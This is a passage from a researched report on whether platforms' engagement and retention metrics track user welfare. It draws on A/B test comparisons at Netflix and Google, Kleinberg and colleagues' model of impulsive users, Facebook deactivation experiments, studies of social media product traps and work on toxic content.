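Several platforms also told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term retention, but the researchers knew of no clear public evidence for this. Meta has since published *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a study of a survey designed to predict whether people return. The survey asked people who had just been shown a video how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". The study collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries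 and included separate surveys on whether a video matched people's interests and whether it was worth their time.

The researchers then tried to predict whether each person would come back and watch videos the next day. A model based on past use and other data was right 78% of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83%, but the answer about whether the video was worth the person's time made no difference.

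This is useful for a platform that wants to predict return visits, but it also suggests that being glad to have watched something is different from coming back the next day. Someone who opens an app every evening out of habit could truthfully say they are very likely to return, whether or not they think it is good for them. The answer may also depend more on the person than on the video. A regular visitor would probably answer "likely" after most videos, which would make the model more accurate even if no single video affected whether people returned.

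An experiment can test whether changing the videos changes how often people return. Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to predict the survey answers, much as YouTube does, then used the prediction, p, to adjust each video's ranking score:

- If p was above 0.76, the video got a fixed bonus.
- If p was below 0.38, the video got a penalty that grew as p fell.
- If p was in between, the score stayed the same.

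In a 14-day A/B test, the new ranking raised sessions per user by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026. The source also labels these figures percentage points, which makes no sense for a count of sessions. The increase is about three extra sessions in every 10,000, and the true effect could be close to zero. Signs of dissatisfaction fell much more, with reported content down about 1.4% and "not interested" clicks down 2.6%, while likes rose slightly. The new ranking seems to have removed some videos that annoyed people, with at most a tiny effect on how often they came back within two weeks.

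Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only next-day return and a 14-day experiment, and don't establish any longer-run value to users. Next-day return is closer than a click to what a platform wants, but it is still a short-run measure. In Facebook's integrity holdout, people without the clickbait filters were still more active after a month, so a 14-day test could easily have favoured leaving the filters off.

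## How often short and long experiments disagree

Facebook's clickbait filters and YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos both looked bad in a short test and good in a long one. But most of the 26 experimentation experts at a workshop held by Sigerson and colleagues did not see such sign reversals as a common problem, according to the workshop's conclusions, published in August 2026. The experts also agreed that published research probably overstates how often reversals happen, because a reversal is more interesting than a short and a long test that agree.

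They named three kinds of change for which reversals are more common:

- changes to the quality or relevance signals in a ranking formula, such as clickbait filters
- heavy monetization in games, which raises revenue until players leave
- some experiments on prices

The pricing results can reverse even if no one's habits change. For example, a home-rental site might test a rule that charges more for nights several months away and lowers the price as the date approaches. The site may lose early bookings during the test, and the late bookings that make up for them arrive after the test ends. Airbnb has found that this "lead-day bias" can give the short-run and long-run effects opposite signs.

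The other two kinds of change directly affect how good the product is for users, so reversals could be rare among all experiments but fairly common among the changes that matter most to user value.

### Comparisons at Netflix, Google and Microsoft

The most detailed public comparison comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) looked at 1,098 versions of the company's personalization algorithms from 200 tests. They compared the launch decisions Netflix would have made using 14 days of data and 63 days of data, if it launched every version with a positive and statistically significant effect. The decisions matched about 95% of the time. No version that would have launched based on the 14-day data was significantly harmful at 63 days.

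The 95% is high mainly because most versions made no detectable difference. Of the versions that passed at 63 days, only 65% had also passed at 14 days. Of those that passed at 14 days, 79% also passed at 63. Together, these percentages imply roughly the following counts.

| | Launch at 63 days | Don't launch at 63 days |
|---|---|---|
| Launch at 14 days | 68 | 18 |
| Don't launch at 14 days | 37 | 975 |

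A team that launched nothing at all would have matched the 63-day decisions about 90% of the time.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many harmful versions the short tests missed. About 21% of the versions had a significant effect, positive or negative, at 63 days, compared with 13.5% at 14 days. Subtracting the versions that passed leaves about 125 harmful ones at 63 days and about 60 at 14 days, so the short tests caught at most half of the harmful versions. A team that launched only versions with a significant gain would still have kept the others out, but a team that also launched neutral-looking ones for other reasons, such as revenue, would have let some through.

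Zhang and colleagues still favour the shorter tests. A team that finds 65% of the good changes needs about 54% more tests to find the same number (1/0.65 is 1.54), and moving from two months to two weeks could free up far more capacity than that. The calculation assumes that the extra ideas are as good as the first ones, that their effects add up, and that extra tests cost almost nothing. If these assumptions hold, a firm can do better commercially with shorter tests, even though it will miss some slow effects.

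In *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (2023), Zito, Greaves and colleagues at Google studied experiments on a large recommendation system where the target was the number of daily users. They defined the long-run effect as the effect in the last seven days of a 30-day experiment. They used 300 experiments to build a surrogate from more sensitive metrics, then checked it on over 500 later experiments. When the long-run effect was significant, the surrogate was significant 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for the short-run effect on daily users. Neither measure pointed the wrong way in these later experiments. In other analyses, the surrogate contradicted the long-run result in fewer than 1% of experiments. For a firm that runs 10,000 experiments a year, that could still mean almost 100 contradictions.

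Sigerson and colleagues also cite *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) as evidence that short-run effects at Google usually point in the right direction. That study used 307 real tests, but it labels its table of agreements and contradictions as synthetic. It reports the real results as a score that subtracts contradictions from agreements, so readers can't tell from the score how many contradictions there were.

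Microsoft's evidence is a single sentence, in which Kohavi and colleagues wrote that they "could not find a single experiment" where a significant result became significant in the opposite direction "due to these effects". The effects were novelty, in which people try a new feature out of curiosity, and primacy, in which people are slower until they get used to a new design. The sentence doesn't cover reversals with other causes, such as lost trust, and the researchers don't say how many experiments they checked or how long the experiments ran.

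There is good reason to be suspicious of apparent reversals. In one experiment, both groups had the same product, yet the measured effect began well below zero and climbed for four days, as if users were warming to a change. The early figures were noise that shrank as more data came in. Even when a change does nothing, the first day's result has a 67% chance of falling outside the range that will contain 95% of results after three weeks. A team that wants its feature to succeed can easily mistake this kind of drift for users learning to like it.

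### What these comparisons could miss

In Facebook's experiment without clickbait filters, the effect changed sign somewhere between one month and two years in, so a comparison that ends after 30 or 63 days provides little evidence about reversals of that kind. YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos still looked harmful after three weeks. In the invented video app from the start of this report, cumulative viewing doesn't fall behind until the twelfth month, and the change would have looked like a success in both the Netflix and the Google comparisons.

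The long-run effect in the Netflix comparison is an average over all 63 days, including the first 14, which also makes agreement more likely. If a change raised viewing by 1% for two weeks and lowered it by 0.2% for the next seven, the average would still be positive, at about 0.07%. Both measurements also come from the same people. If chance put keener viewers in one group, that group would tend to look better at both 14 and 63 days, even if the change had done nothing.

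Small effects that grow slowly are a more common problem than reversals. Experts at the workshop said that on social media a ranking change can take about a month to reach half of its final effect on daily users. If the effect follows an exponential curve like the one Google found for ads, it reaches only 28% of its final size by day 14 and 75% by day 60. A change that will eventually cost a platform 0.5% of its daily users would show a loss of 0.14% on day 14, which a test could easily miss. The short-term and long-term effects are in the same direction, but the firm may launch the change without knowing about the loss.

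Effects can also fade. Pinterest tested badges, the markers on an app's icon that signal something new, for more than a year. The gain in daily users fell from 7% to 2.5%. Launching the badges was still the right decision by that measure, but a forecast based on the early result would have been almost three times the later gain.

The changes that firms test for a long time are not typical either. According to Sigerson and colleagues, teams usually end an ordinary test once they see a very large effect, good or bad, and firms tend to reserve dedicated long-term holdouts for their most important changes. Because tests of obviously bad changes end early, there is less evidence about how harmful effects develop than about how beneficial ones do. Kohavi and colleagues advised stopping such tests, saying there was little value in extending an experiment that was significantly negative after a couple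 of weeks. A team that followed their advice would have stopped Facebook's notification filter and YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos if the early losses had been significant, and recorded both as failures. This may explain some of the missing reversals.

Short tests also include too many heavy users, because someone who visits once a month may not appear during a one-week test. LinkedIn's occasional visitors took longer to respond to ads than its daily visitors did, so short tests may undercount the people whose behaviour takes longest to change.

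The workshop's experts acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time. Their view that reversals are rare deserves some weight because it draws on private experience with many more experiments than anyone has published. But most of that experience comes from the same short tests, and most of the experts work, or have worked, for companies that rely on such tests.

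This evidence supports a limited version of the self-interest argument's second premise, that a firm can detect a loss and trace it to its cause. A large platform can do this if it decides in advance to run a long experiment on one change, and at least seven platforms have run such experiments for three months or more. But a firm that runs tens of thousands of tests a year can test only a tiny fraction of its changes this way. If one of the other changes caused a slow loss, the loss might appear in a holdout group's results, mixed in with the effects of everything else the firm launched.

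### Feeds in time order

In both short and long experiments, feeds ranked by predicted engagement, a much-criticised practice, consistently get more use than roughly time-ordered ones. Cunningham and colleagues report that in 2018, Facebook users with a mostly time-ordered feed spent 3% less time on the site after ten days, and their time on the site was still falling when the experiment ended. In the 2020 experiments, users with time-ordered feeds spent an average of 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months. Twitter has kept a group of users on a time-ordered feed since 2016, and a 2022 paper found that they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users.

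The two Facebook experiments differed in more than length, so the gap between 3% and 20% can't all be due to time. Still, a ten-day test would have shown the right direction for the effect but probably understated its size. In the long experiments that other platforms described to Cunningham and colleagues, the losses lasted for months or years.

These experiments don't isolate the effect of predicting engagement, because the ranked feeds also took quality into account, and the time-ordered feeds typically kept some quality filters and rules to ensure variety. Friends and publishers were also still posting for an audience with ranked feeds, so the effect on use could have been larger or smaller if everyone had switched to time-ordered feeds.

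The results are good evidence against the idea that engagement ranking as a whole raises short-term engagement but drives users away over time. They don't show that the current weights are the best, even for retention. A ranked feed could well retain more users than a time-ordered one but fewer than a ranked feed with less weight on clicks and more on quality, as Facebook's experiment without clickbait filters suggests.

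### Predicting the long run from the first two weeks

Since firms can't run most tests for long enough, they rely on surrogates. Netflix's version used only early values of the outcome that it wanted to predict:

predicted 63-day average = b₀ + b₁ × (day 1) + b₂ × (day 2) + … + b₁₄ × (day 14)

Zhang and colleagues estimated the weights, b, from either the same people's behaviour before the test or a similar test. They then compared the average predictions for people with the new version and people with the old one.

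According to the workshop, this kind of surrogate is often hard to beat, partly because the early days are part of the long-run average. Stakeholders can also understand it, while a complicated index may move for reasons nobody can explain. The surrogate works less well when the outcome is rare, as with holiday bookings, or when a firm can raise this month's revenue at the expense of engagement. It is also unreliable for new products and radical redesigns, where past behaviour is a poor guide.

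Any surrogate of this kind depends on the strong assumption that the whole long-run effect of a change passes through what the surrogate measures in the first two weeks. A change that gradually reduces trust breaks this assumption. So does any permanent change to a ranking formula, because it keeps affecting people after the test ends.

Another problem is that many firms build their surrogates from records of ordinary use, which may not show what causes people to visit. Say that people who write comments visit on 20 days a month and people who don't visit on 12. A surrogate based on these records might predict eight extra days for each person a change persuades to comment. But people may both comment and visit often because they have free time, which a prompt to comment won't give them. Pandora's ordinary records misled researchers in much the same way about how listeners respond to ads.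 The margin of error doesn't account for this problem, since it covers only chance variation.

Two organisations at the workshop nevertheless found that launch decisions based on such surrogates largely matched those based on long-run outcomes. A surrogate can give the wrong effect size and still lead to the right decision. But firms have so few long experiments that their checks often can't detect when a surrogate no longer predicts long-run outcomes.

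Experiments are a safer source, but they can also make a surrogate look better than it is. If the group with the new version happens to contain more enthusiastic users, its early clicks and later visits will both be high, so the two will be correlated for reasons unrelated to the change. In a simulated example by Tripuraneni and colleagues, the true short-run and long-run effects have a correlation of 0.2, but the noise in the two measurements has a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance of the true effects, so the measured effects have a correlation of about 0.53. In Google's real data, the noise in many metrics had a correlation of about 0.6 with the long-run outcome. Analysts can correct for this by estimating the noise separately, or by splitting each experiment's users in half and comparing early results from one half with later results from the other.

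The best surrogate also depends on the number of users in the test. Tripuraneni and colleagues judge a metric by how well its measured effect tracks the true long-run effect:

quality = true correlation ÷ √(1 + noise ÷ signal)

The signal is how much the metric's true effect varies between experiments, and the noise shrinks as the test gets larger. In a hypothetical example, a surrogate that follows the target closely can perform worse than one that follows it less closely.

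| Short-run metric | True correlation with long-run effect | Noise ÷ signal | Quality | Quality with 16 times as many users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 0.9 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Saved videos | 0.6 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

In the smaller test, the team is better off tracking saved videos. A small platform may therefore have to rely on metrics that are less closely tied to its goals, even if its analysts know about the better one.

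Surrogates can also fail because teams try to raise them. One workshop participant gave the example of a firm that finds that engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60. A team could then send users a notification every seven days, which would raise day-7 engagement without giving users a better reason to return on day 60. The correlation came from people who returned on their own, so it is weak evidence about people who return because of a notification. For similar reasons, the experts warned against using a surrogate from notification experiments to judge ranking changes.

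Zito and colleagues recommend checking surrogates against a long-term holdout group that receives none of the launches justified using the surrogate, and say Google refits its surrogate every five or six months. Netflix has tested surrogates by the decisions they lead to. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), its researchers used 123 past tests to estimate how much each of several launch rules would have raised the company's main metric in total. A new surrogate did better than the existing one, so Netflix adopted it and had computed it for 257 tests by the time of the paper. This approach can be used without knowing why a surrogate works, as long as future tests resemble past ones.

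### New surrogates for retention at Pinterest and Meta

In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest looked for early signs of retention among people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. They looked at what these people did on a given day and whether they were among the roughly 4% who were then active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks.

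Some signals changed direction depending on how the researchers measured them. People were more likely to become regular users when they clicked on more posts, or looked briefly at more topics, than usual. But when the researchers counted these actions per post seen and compared them with each person's usual rate, the relationship became negative. The raw counts had mostly reflected how much people browsed. Saving posts and exploring related ones in depth predicted regular use by both measures. Participants at Cunningham and colleagues' earlier workshop had similarly observed that actions requiring more effort, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking an item, tend to matter more for retention.

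The predictions were only moderately good. Given one person who became a regular user and one who didn't, the model would rank them correctly about 65 to 70% of the time. Wang and colleagues also found that people returned sooner after longer sessions, with a median difference of about 2.2 hours between sessions above and below five minutes. They acknowledge that this evidence is observational, and free time could again explain both the longer session and the quicker return.

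Pinterest then changed its ranking models to give a post some credit when people who open it go on to save or download other posts in the same session, with less credit for later actions. The models also penalize posts that people open and leave almost immediately. Wang and colleagues report that these changes improved both engagement and measures related to retention in live tests, and Pinterest now uses the method in its home feed, search and notifications. These tests are stronger evidence than the original screening because random assignment rules out free time as an explanation.

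Meta uses random assignment at an earlier stage, to build the surrogate. Sigerson and colleagues report that Meta treats past experiments as "instruments" for a model that predicts the long-run effects of new ones. Such a model generally learns from differences in behaviour that the experiments caused, not from existing differences between heavy and light users. The method needs many long experiments. To learn a surrogate with ten ingredients from experiments alone, a firm needs at least ten long experiments on similar kinds of change, and many platforms don't have enough.

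## Whether users who stay are better off

Pinterest and Meta designed these surrogates to predict whether people will come back. Even a perfect prediction would indicate user value only if people stop using products that are bad for them. The first premise of the self-interest argument, that harm to users shows up later as lost use or revenue, depends on the same assumption. But someone can keep opening an app on impulse, or because all their friends are on it, long after it has stopped doing them much good. A mathematical model shows how much a user can lose without leaving, and several experiments suggest that some real users keep using products that make them worse off.

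### A user with two sides

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, even though the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

In their model, a person watches a stream of items, such as short videos. The person's deliberate side knows what they want in the long run, while their impulsive side reacts only to the current item. A visit works like this:

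1. The deliberate side decides whether to open the app. It estimates what the whole visit will be worth, including any time the impulsive side will waste, and stays away if the answer is negative.
2. While the person is still interested, each item is worth v on average. The same time spent on something else would have been worth W, so the net gain per item is v − W.
3. After each item, there is a chance q that the person still wants more. Otherwise they are done, and any further items are worth nothing to them.
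4. Each item also has a chance p of hooking the impulsive side, which then goes straight on to the next one. Someone who is done can leave only after an item that fails to hook them.

The researchers call p the content's "moreishness". The model gives two averages for people who open the app:

net utility per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items the person wanted and the second covers the extra ones. The platform sees only the number of items.

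For example, in a video app where v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, the user wants five videos per visit on average and gains 1 from each. They lose 1 on every extra video because they could have been doing something else. The table shows what happens as the platform finds videos that are harder to stop watching but no more valuable.

| Chance that a video hooks the user (p) | Videos per visit | User's net utility per visit |
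|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove in their Proposition 3.1 that when the platform can change only p, the longest visits leave the user with no net benefit. If the user still gains something from a visit, the platform can raise p slightly and get a longer visit without driving them away. Visits are therefore longest when the user's net utility is zero, just before they would quit.

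The threat of losing users therefore keeps a platform from making them worse off than if they left, but gives it no reason to make them better off than that. A platform that tried a p of 0.85 would lose its user, notice the loss and reverse the change, as the self-interest argument predicts. But it would go back only to 0.83, where the user gains nothing from visiting, and not to 0, where the user gains 5. As p rises from 0 to 0.83, the user loses the whole benefit of the app while the platform's figures keep improving.

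Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants to make its users happy and misreads long visits as a sign of success. Better measurement would fix that mistake, but a platform that earned money from each video would choose a p of 0.83 even if it could measure utility perfectly.

Real users differ, so they wouldn't all quit at once, and the first departures would give the platform some warning. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest watching the number of users as well as the length of their visits. Suppose W varies evenly across users from 0.5 to 1.5, so that some have better alternatives than others. When p reaches 0.83, those who still visit watch ten videos instead of five, but half of the users have left, so total viewing is no higher than at the start. A platform that tracked total viewing would stop raising p much earlier, at about 6.7 videos per visit, just before anyone left. Even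 by then, the average user would have lost a third of their benefit, and users with the best alternatives would have lost all of it. Those with the worst alternatives would keep most of theirs.

Making content more moreish can sometimes help users. If each video's value also rises with p, from 2 to a maximum of 2.8, the user is best off at a p of 0.5, with a net utility of 6. Up to that point, a platform that lengthens visits also helps its users. But visits are longest at a p of about 0.9, where the user watches 13.6 videos and again gains nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that if none of the content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, choosing it by engagement works nearly as well for users as choosing it by utility.

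The floor holds only if the user's deliberate side decides whether to open the app and correctly predicts how the visit will go. People who open an app out of habit, or who always expect to watch just one video, could end up below zero and still come back. The model also treats the value of not using the app, W, as fixed, but on a social network W may fall as more of a person's friends join.

### Paying people to stop

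To test whether people are better off with Facebook, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, randomly assigned some users to deactivate it for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who did spent less time online and more time on offline activities, such as watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news, held less polarized political views and reported higher well-being.

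After the experiment ended, people who had taken a break from Facebook used it much less than before and placed a lower value on it. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual measures of what people gain from Facebook may overstate it. Some participants may have missed it less than they had expected, which would mean they had misjudged their visits. Others may have lost the habit. They had not taken the break on their own, so Facebook's retention figures from before the experiment would not have indicated that a break would make people feel better.

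People know when they have left Facebook, which weakens the result. Those who believe that social media is bad for them may report feeling better partly because they expected to. The weeks before an election may also be an unusually unpleasant time to be on Facebook.

*Digital Addiction*, a 2022 study by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, examined self-control more directly. According to *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025), the researchers paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use, and use fell by 56 minutes a day. So people gave up almost an hour a day for about $2.33. The response to payment alone doesn't show poor self-control, since the last hour of almost any activity is worth less than the first. But Kleinberg and colleagues cite the study as evidence of self-control problems with social media,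 and say that habit formation may play a major role in overuse. Their model leaves out habits. If watching tonight makes it harder to stop tomorrow, each extra video leaves the user worse off than the model implies.

### Apps that people use but would rather nobody had

Someone with perfect self-control can also be stuck on a platform. A student may dislike Instagram but join because everyone else on campus makes plans there. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, call this a product market trap, in which people use a product they would prefer did not exist.

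*Product market traps in social media* (2026) also describes an experiment that tested for such traps among more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers first asked how much money each student would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They told students that a computer would pick a payment at random, and that they would get the offer only if their answers implied that they would accept it. This gives people a reason to answer honestly, because exaggerating could make them miss an offer they would have liked.

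The next question was the same, except that the researchers would also ask the other participants at the student's university to deactivate. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, to have all the participants at their university, including themselves, deactivate. In the table, a positive figure means people would need payment to give up the app, and a negative one means they would pay to get rid of it.

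| Average value of four weeks of access | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users, if everyone else stays | $55 | $47 |
| Users, if others are asked to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Users, compared with nobody having it | −$24 | −$6 |
| Users and nonusers, compared with nobody having it | −$43 | −$9 |

The first and third rows together show how strong the trap is. The average TikTok user is $24 worse off than if nobody on campus had the app. If they quit alone, they would be another $55 worse off, or $79 in total. So they stay, and by staying they add to the pressure on everyone else. The same sum for Instagram is $53. (This assumes that students who wanted a collective break were thinking about their own experience, and not about what would be good for their classmates.)

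In the model of the two-sided user, this corresponds to a fall in W. Each visit still leaves the user better off than being the only one left out, so the option to leave still sets a minimum on user value. But that minimum falls as the platform grows, and it can end up well below what the user would have if the platform didn't exist.

An A/B test would miss this because nearly everyone outside the test group stays on the platform, so it measures something like the $55 and never the −$24. The same applies to the estimates of Facebook's value by Brynjolfsson and colleagues and by Goodman and colleagues.

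Bursztyn and colleagues also point out that a firm can increase demand for its product by making things worse for people who don't use it. For example, TikTok hides comments from people without an account, and X hides full threads. This is a counterexample to the first premise, because harming non-users increases the firm's user count. In *How do social media platforms trap users in networks they would rather leave?*, Donaldson (2026) describes research at the UNSW Business School that similarly concludes that a platform doesn't need to addict people if it can make leaving worse than staying.

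The dollar figures need some care, because a month in which the whole campus takes a break may appeal to students as an experience even if they wouldn't want the app gone for good. When asked directly whether they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok, only 33% of its users said yes, although 60% had put a negative value on having it on campus. For Instagram the gap ran the other way, with 57% preferring a world without it and 46% putting a negative value on it. On both measures, many users would rather everyone went without the app, but the shares differ.

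Students didn't wish every app away. Only 5% preferred a world without Maps, which the researchers included as a comparison because it has no social side. Among users who did wish the platforms away, fear of missing out was the most common main reason for staying, given by 76% of this group on Instagram and 40% on TikTok. The researchers acknowledge that college students aren't typical of all users, and that older adults may worry less about missing out. Some of the researchers also founded Nomo, a company that helps groups take breaks from social media together, so they have a financial interest in the idea.

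### Hiding hostile posts

Platforms could still improve the experience of people who feel they can't leave. Whether they have a commercial reason to do so depends on how removing content that people dislike affects use. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested this with a browser extension, much like the one in the study of Facebook ads. They recruited 742 people, mostly through ads on Twitter, and recorded their activity on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for two weeks. For the next six weeks, the extension hid toxic posts, comments and replies from a randomly chosen group without telling them. It treated a text as toxic if software estimated that more than 30% of people would call it toxic.

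This removed 7% of what people would have seen and lowered the average toxicity of what remained by 73%. People in this group then used the platforms less:

- Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or about 9%.
- The number of ads they saw fell by 27% on Facebook and 6% on Twitter.
- An index of engagement across all three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations.
- Time on 38 similar websites where the extension hid nothing, such as Reddit, rose by 1.8 minutes a day, or 22%.

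The people who saw fewer toxic posts also wrote posts that were less toxic, by about 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. A platform that hid toxic posts for everyone would therefore reduce toxicity more than the extension did, since there would be less of it to hide. But the platform might lose ad revenue, and some of its users might move to competitors that hadn't made the change.

Lower use could mean that people enjoyed the cleaner feeds less. The researchers tested this in a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to click through to the comments, an increase of 18%, even though they earned nothing extra for it. The researchers then asked how much money people would want in exchange for reading more posts of the same kind. There was some evidence that people wanted more for a hateful post than for a similar neutral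 one, which suggests they found it unpleasant to read. There was no such difference between a post that was profane but not hateful and its milder version, and people rated the profane one as more entertaining.

People seem to click on hateful posts without enjoying them, as the impulsive side of the user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model would, but the evidence that they dislike reading them is only suggestive. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues wrote in the abstract of the 2025 version of their paper that engagement and welfare are "not necessarily aligned". When they revised the paper in May 2026, they dropped this claim from the abstract but kept the main results.

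The experiment also doesn't show that hiding toxic posts would reduce use permanently. It lasted six weeks, and an early loss could later turn into a gain, as it did with Facebook's clickbait filters.

Newer research also casts doubt on how much platforms have to give up. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment that compared three feeds: one ranked by predicted engagement, one in time order, and one that gave less weight to very frequent posters and toxic posts and more to constructive discussion. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before. This is good news for users, but the extension experiment found a drop in time spent, which can happen even when people enjoy a feed just as much.

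### What Twitter's users said they wanted

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose (revealed preference). Stated preference is what people say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the two on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). In February 2023, they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the first ten that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten latest from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet, including whether the user wanted to see others like it.

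People use Twitter's ranked feed more than its time-ordered feed, but they said they wanted the ranked feed's tweets only slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations. They wanted its political tweets less than those in the time-ordered feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. This second result compares political tweets in the two feeds, although Cunningham and colleagues summarise it as if people had liked political tweets less than other tweets.

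Both differences are modest. Users could answer yes, indifferent or no, scored as 1, 0 and −1, so a standard deviation can't be larger than 1. A difference of 0.06 standard deviations therefore means that at most 6 in every 100 answers moved up one step, and 0.18 means that at most 18 moved down one step.

The ranked feed had a larger effect on emotions. Its tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. Before the study, Milli and colleagues had predicted that the ranked feed would leave readers happier and less angry. They reasoned that platforms choose their ranking by testing what brings people back, and that pleasant feelings should bring them back. This is essentially the self-interest argument. The prediction was the only one of their five main predictions that failed. Readers did feel happier, by 0.12 standard deviations, but they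 also felt angrier, by 0.27, as well as sadder and more anxious.

The researchers then built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets, out of about 20, that the user had most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed, mostly because it left out tweets from the user's political opponents. It contained less hostility towards the user's own side than the ranked feed did, but about as much towards the other side. People who choose more deliberately may therefore choose a feed that is more comfortable but also more one-sided. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, so they couldn't tell what a platform with millions of tweets might find.

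### How large the harm is

Many people value these services. About 90% of the users in Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment wanted payment to give up TikTok or Instagram while others kept using it. Even when they compared having the app with nobody on campus having it, 40% of TikTok users and 54% of Instagram users did not put a negative value on it. A ban would help the users who did, but it would take something from many of the rest. This is one reason the researchers prefer narrower measures, such as limits on features that make people feel left out.

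Measured harms are also often small, or too small to detect, as in Facebook's survey of well-being. Milli and colleagues found that single tweets from a ranked feed made people feel worse about their political opponents. But in the 2020 experiments with time-ordered feeds on Facebook and Instagram, researchers found no significant change in these feelings over three months. The feelings a tweet provokes may fade quickly, or people may see too many other things for the ranking to matter.

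But these experiments compare versions of a feed, so they can't show whether people would be better off without the platform. They also can't detect harm that reaches both groups, such as angrier posts from people who write for a ranked feed. The small effects are good evidence that a user doesn't gain or lose much when the platform changes only that user's feed.

Stated preferences have problems too. The participants in Milli and colleagues' study answered questions about some 20 tweets in a row, and although the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, the rest may still have been tired. They were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter's users overall. People may also tell a researcher what they think they ought to want. Someone who says they would rather watch fewer celebrity videos may be right about what is good for them, or may be embarrassed by something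 that does them no harm. Kleinberg and colleagues assume in their model that the deliberate side's preferences are the real ones. Someone who thinks an evening of silly videos was a fine way to relax, whatever they said about it the next morning, would reject that assumption and find less harm in the same behaviour.

A much larger study, NYU CSMaP's *Testing the Causal Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe*, is under way. Researchers plan to have more than 8,000 people in 23 countries reduce their social media use for two weeks, and to measure their well-being, knowledge of the news, exposure to hostility online and attitudes towards other groups. Data collection will continue through 2026. The results should show whether the gain in well-being that Allcott and colleagues found among American Facebook users also appears in countries with different levels of income, inequality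 and democracy. The study won't test for the trap that Bursztyn and colleagues describe, because the participants' friends will still be online.

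## Whether retention would reveal a change in what users want

The students who wished that nobody on campus had TikTok kept using it, but they could tell researchers about that wish when asked. Someone whose tastes have changed may have no complaint to report. Changed tastes are therefore the hardest case for the fourth premise of the self-interest argument, that the signals a firm counts as loss also reflect damage to what users want.

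### Three users of one feed

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe join a social network to keep up with old friends. Over the next year, its ranking increasingly favours arguments between strangers, which attract more comments. Ana finds the arguments tiresome and stops opening the app. Ben opens it every evening out of habit and regrets the time he spent. Chloe comes to enjoy the arguments more than news of her friends.

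| User | Visits after a year | Ratings of the quarrels | Where the loss shows up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | None | None, since she has left | Retention |
| Ben | Daily | Low | Surveys |
| Chloe | Daily, and longer than before | High | Nowhere |

The self-interest argument works for Ana. It works for Ben only if the firm surveys him and gives his answers enough weight. The self-control experiments suggest that people like Ben exist, though Kleinberg and colleagues warn that treating all online content as addictive would be as wrong as ignoring the problem. Chloe looks like a success by every measure the firm has. If the change in her is a harm, surveying her more often would only make the firm more confident in its ranking.

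The firm might still get an indirect warning from new members, who arrive with the tastes that Chloe used to have and would leave if the feed suited only people like her. But a personalised system can show newcomers their friends' news and add quarrels gradually. Advertisers might also object to the quarrels, as Clegg's version of the argument supposes, but their objections would depend on what is good for their brands.

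### When a changed preference is a worse one

Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), treat a preference as a mental state that compares two alternatives and guides the choice between them. Some preferences change because people learn something about the world, while others change fundamentally. If Chloe always wanted to be entertained and has discovered that quarrels entertain her, she has only learned a fact. If she now cares less about her friends, her preferences have changed fundamentally, but her clicks could look the same in both cases.

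Calling a fundamental change in what users want "degradation" requires a standard to judge it by. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) raises the same problem for AI systems in general. In its example, an assistant must choose between respecting Alice's original preference for healthy food and the autonomy of "current Alice", who wants something else. There are at least three ways to judge such a case.

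Judged by her earlier preferences, Chloe is worse off, because the feed now gives her little of what she joined for. Using this standard helps protect people from having their tastes rewritten, but it also counts changes that most people welcome as harm, such as when someone subscribes to a music service for pop songs and learns to love jazz. The result also depends on which earlier date is used for comparison.

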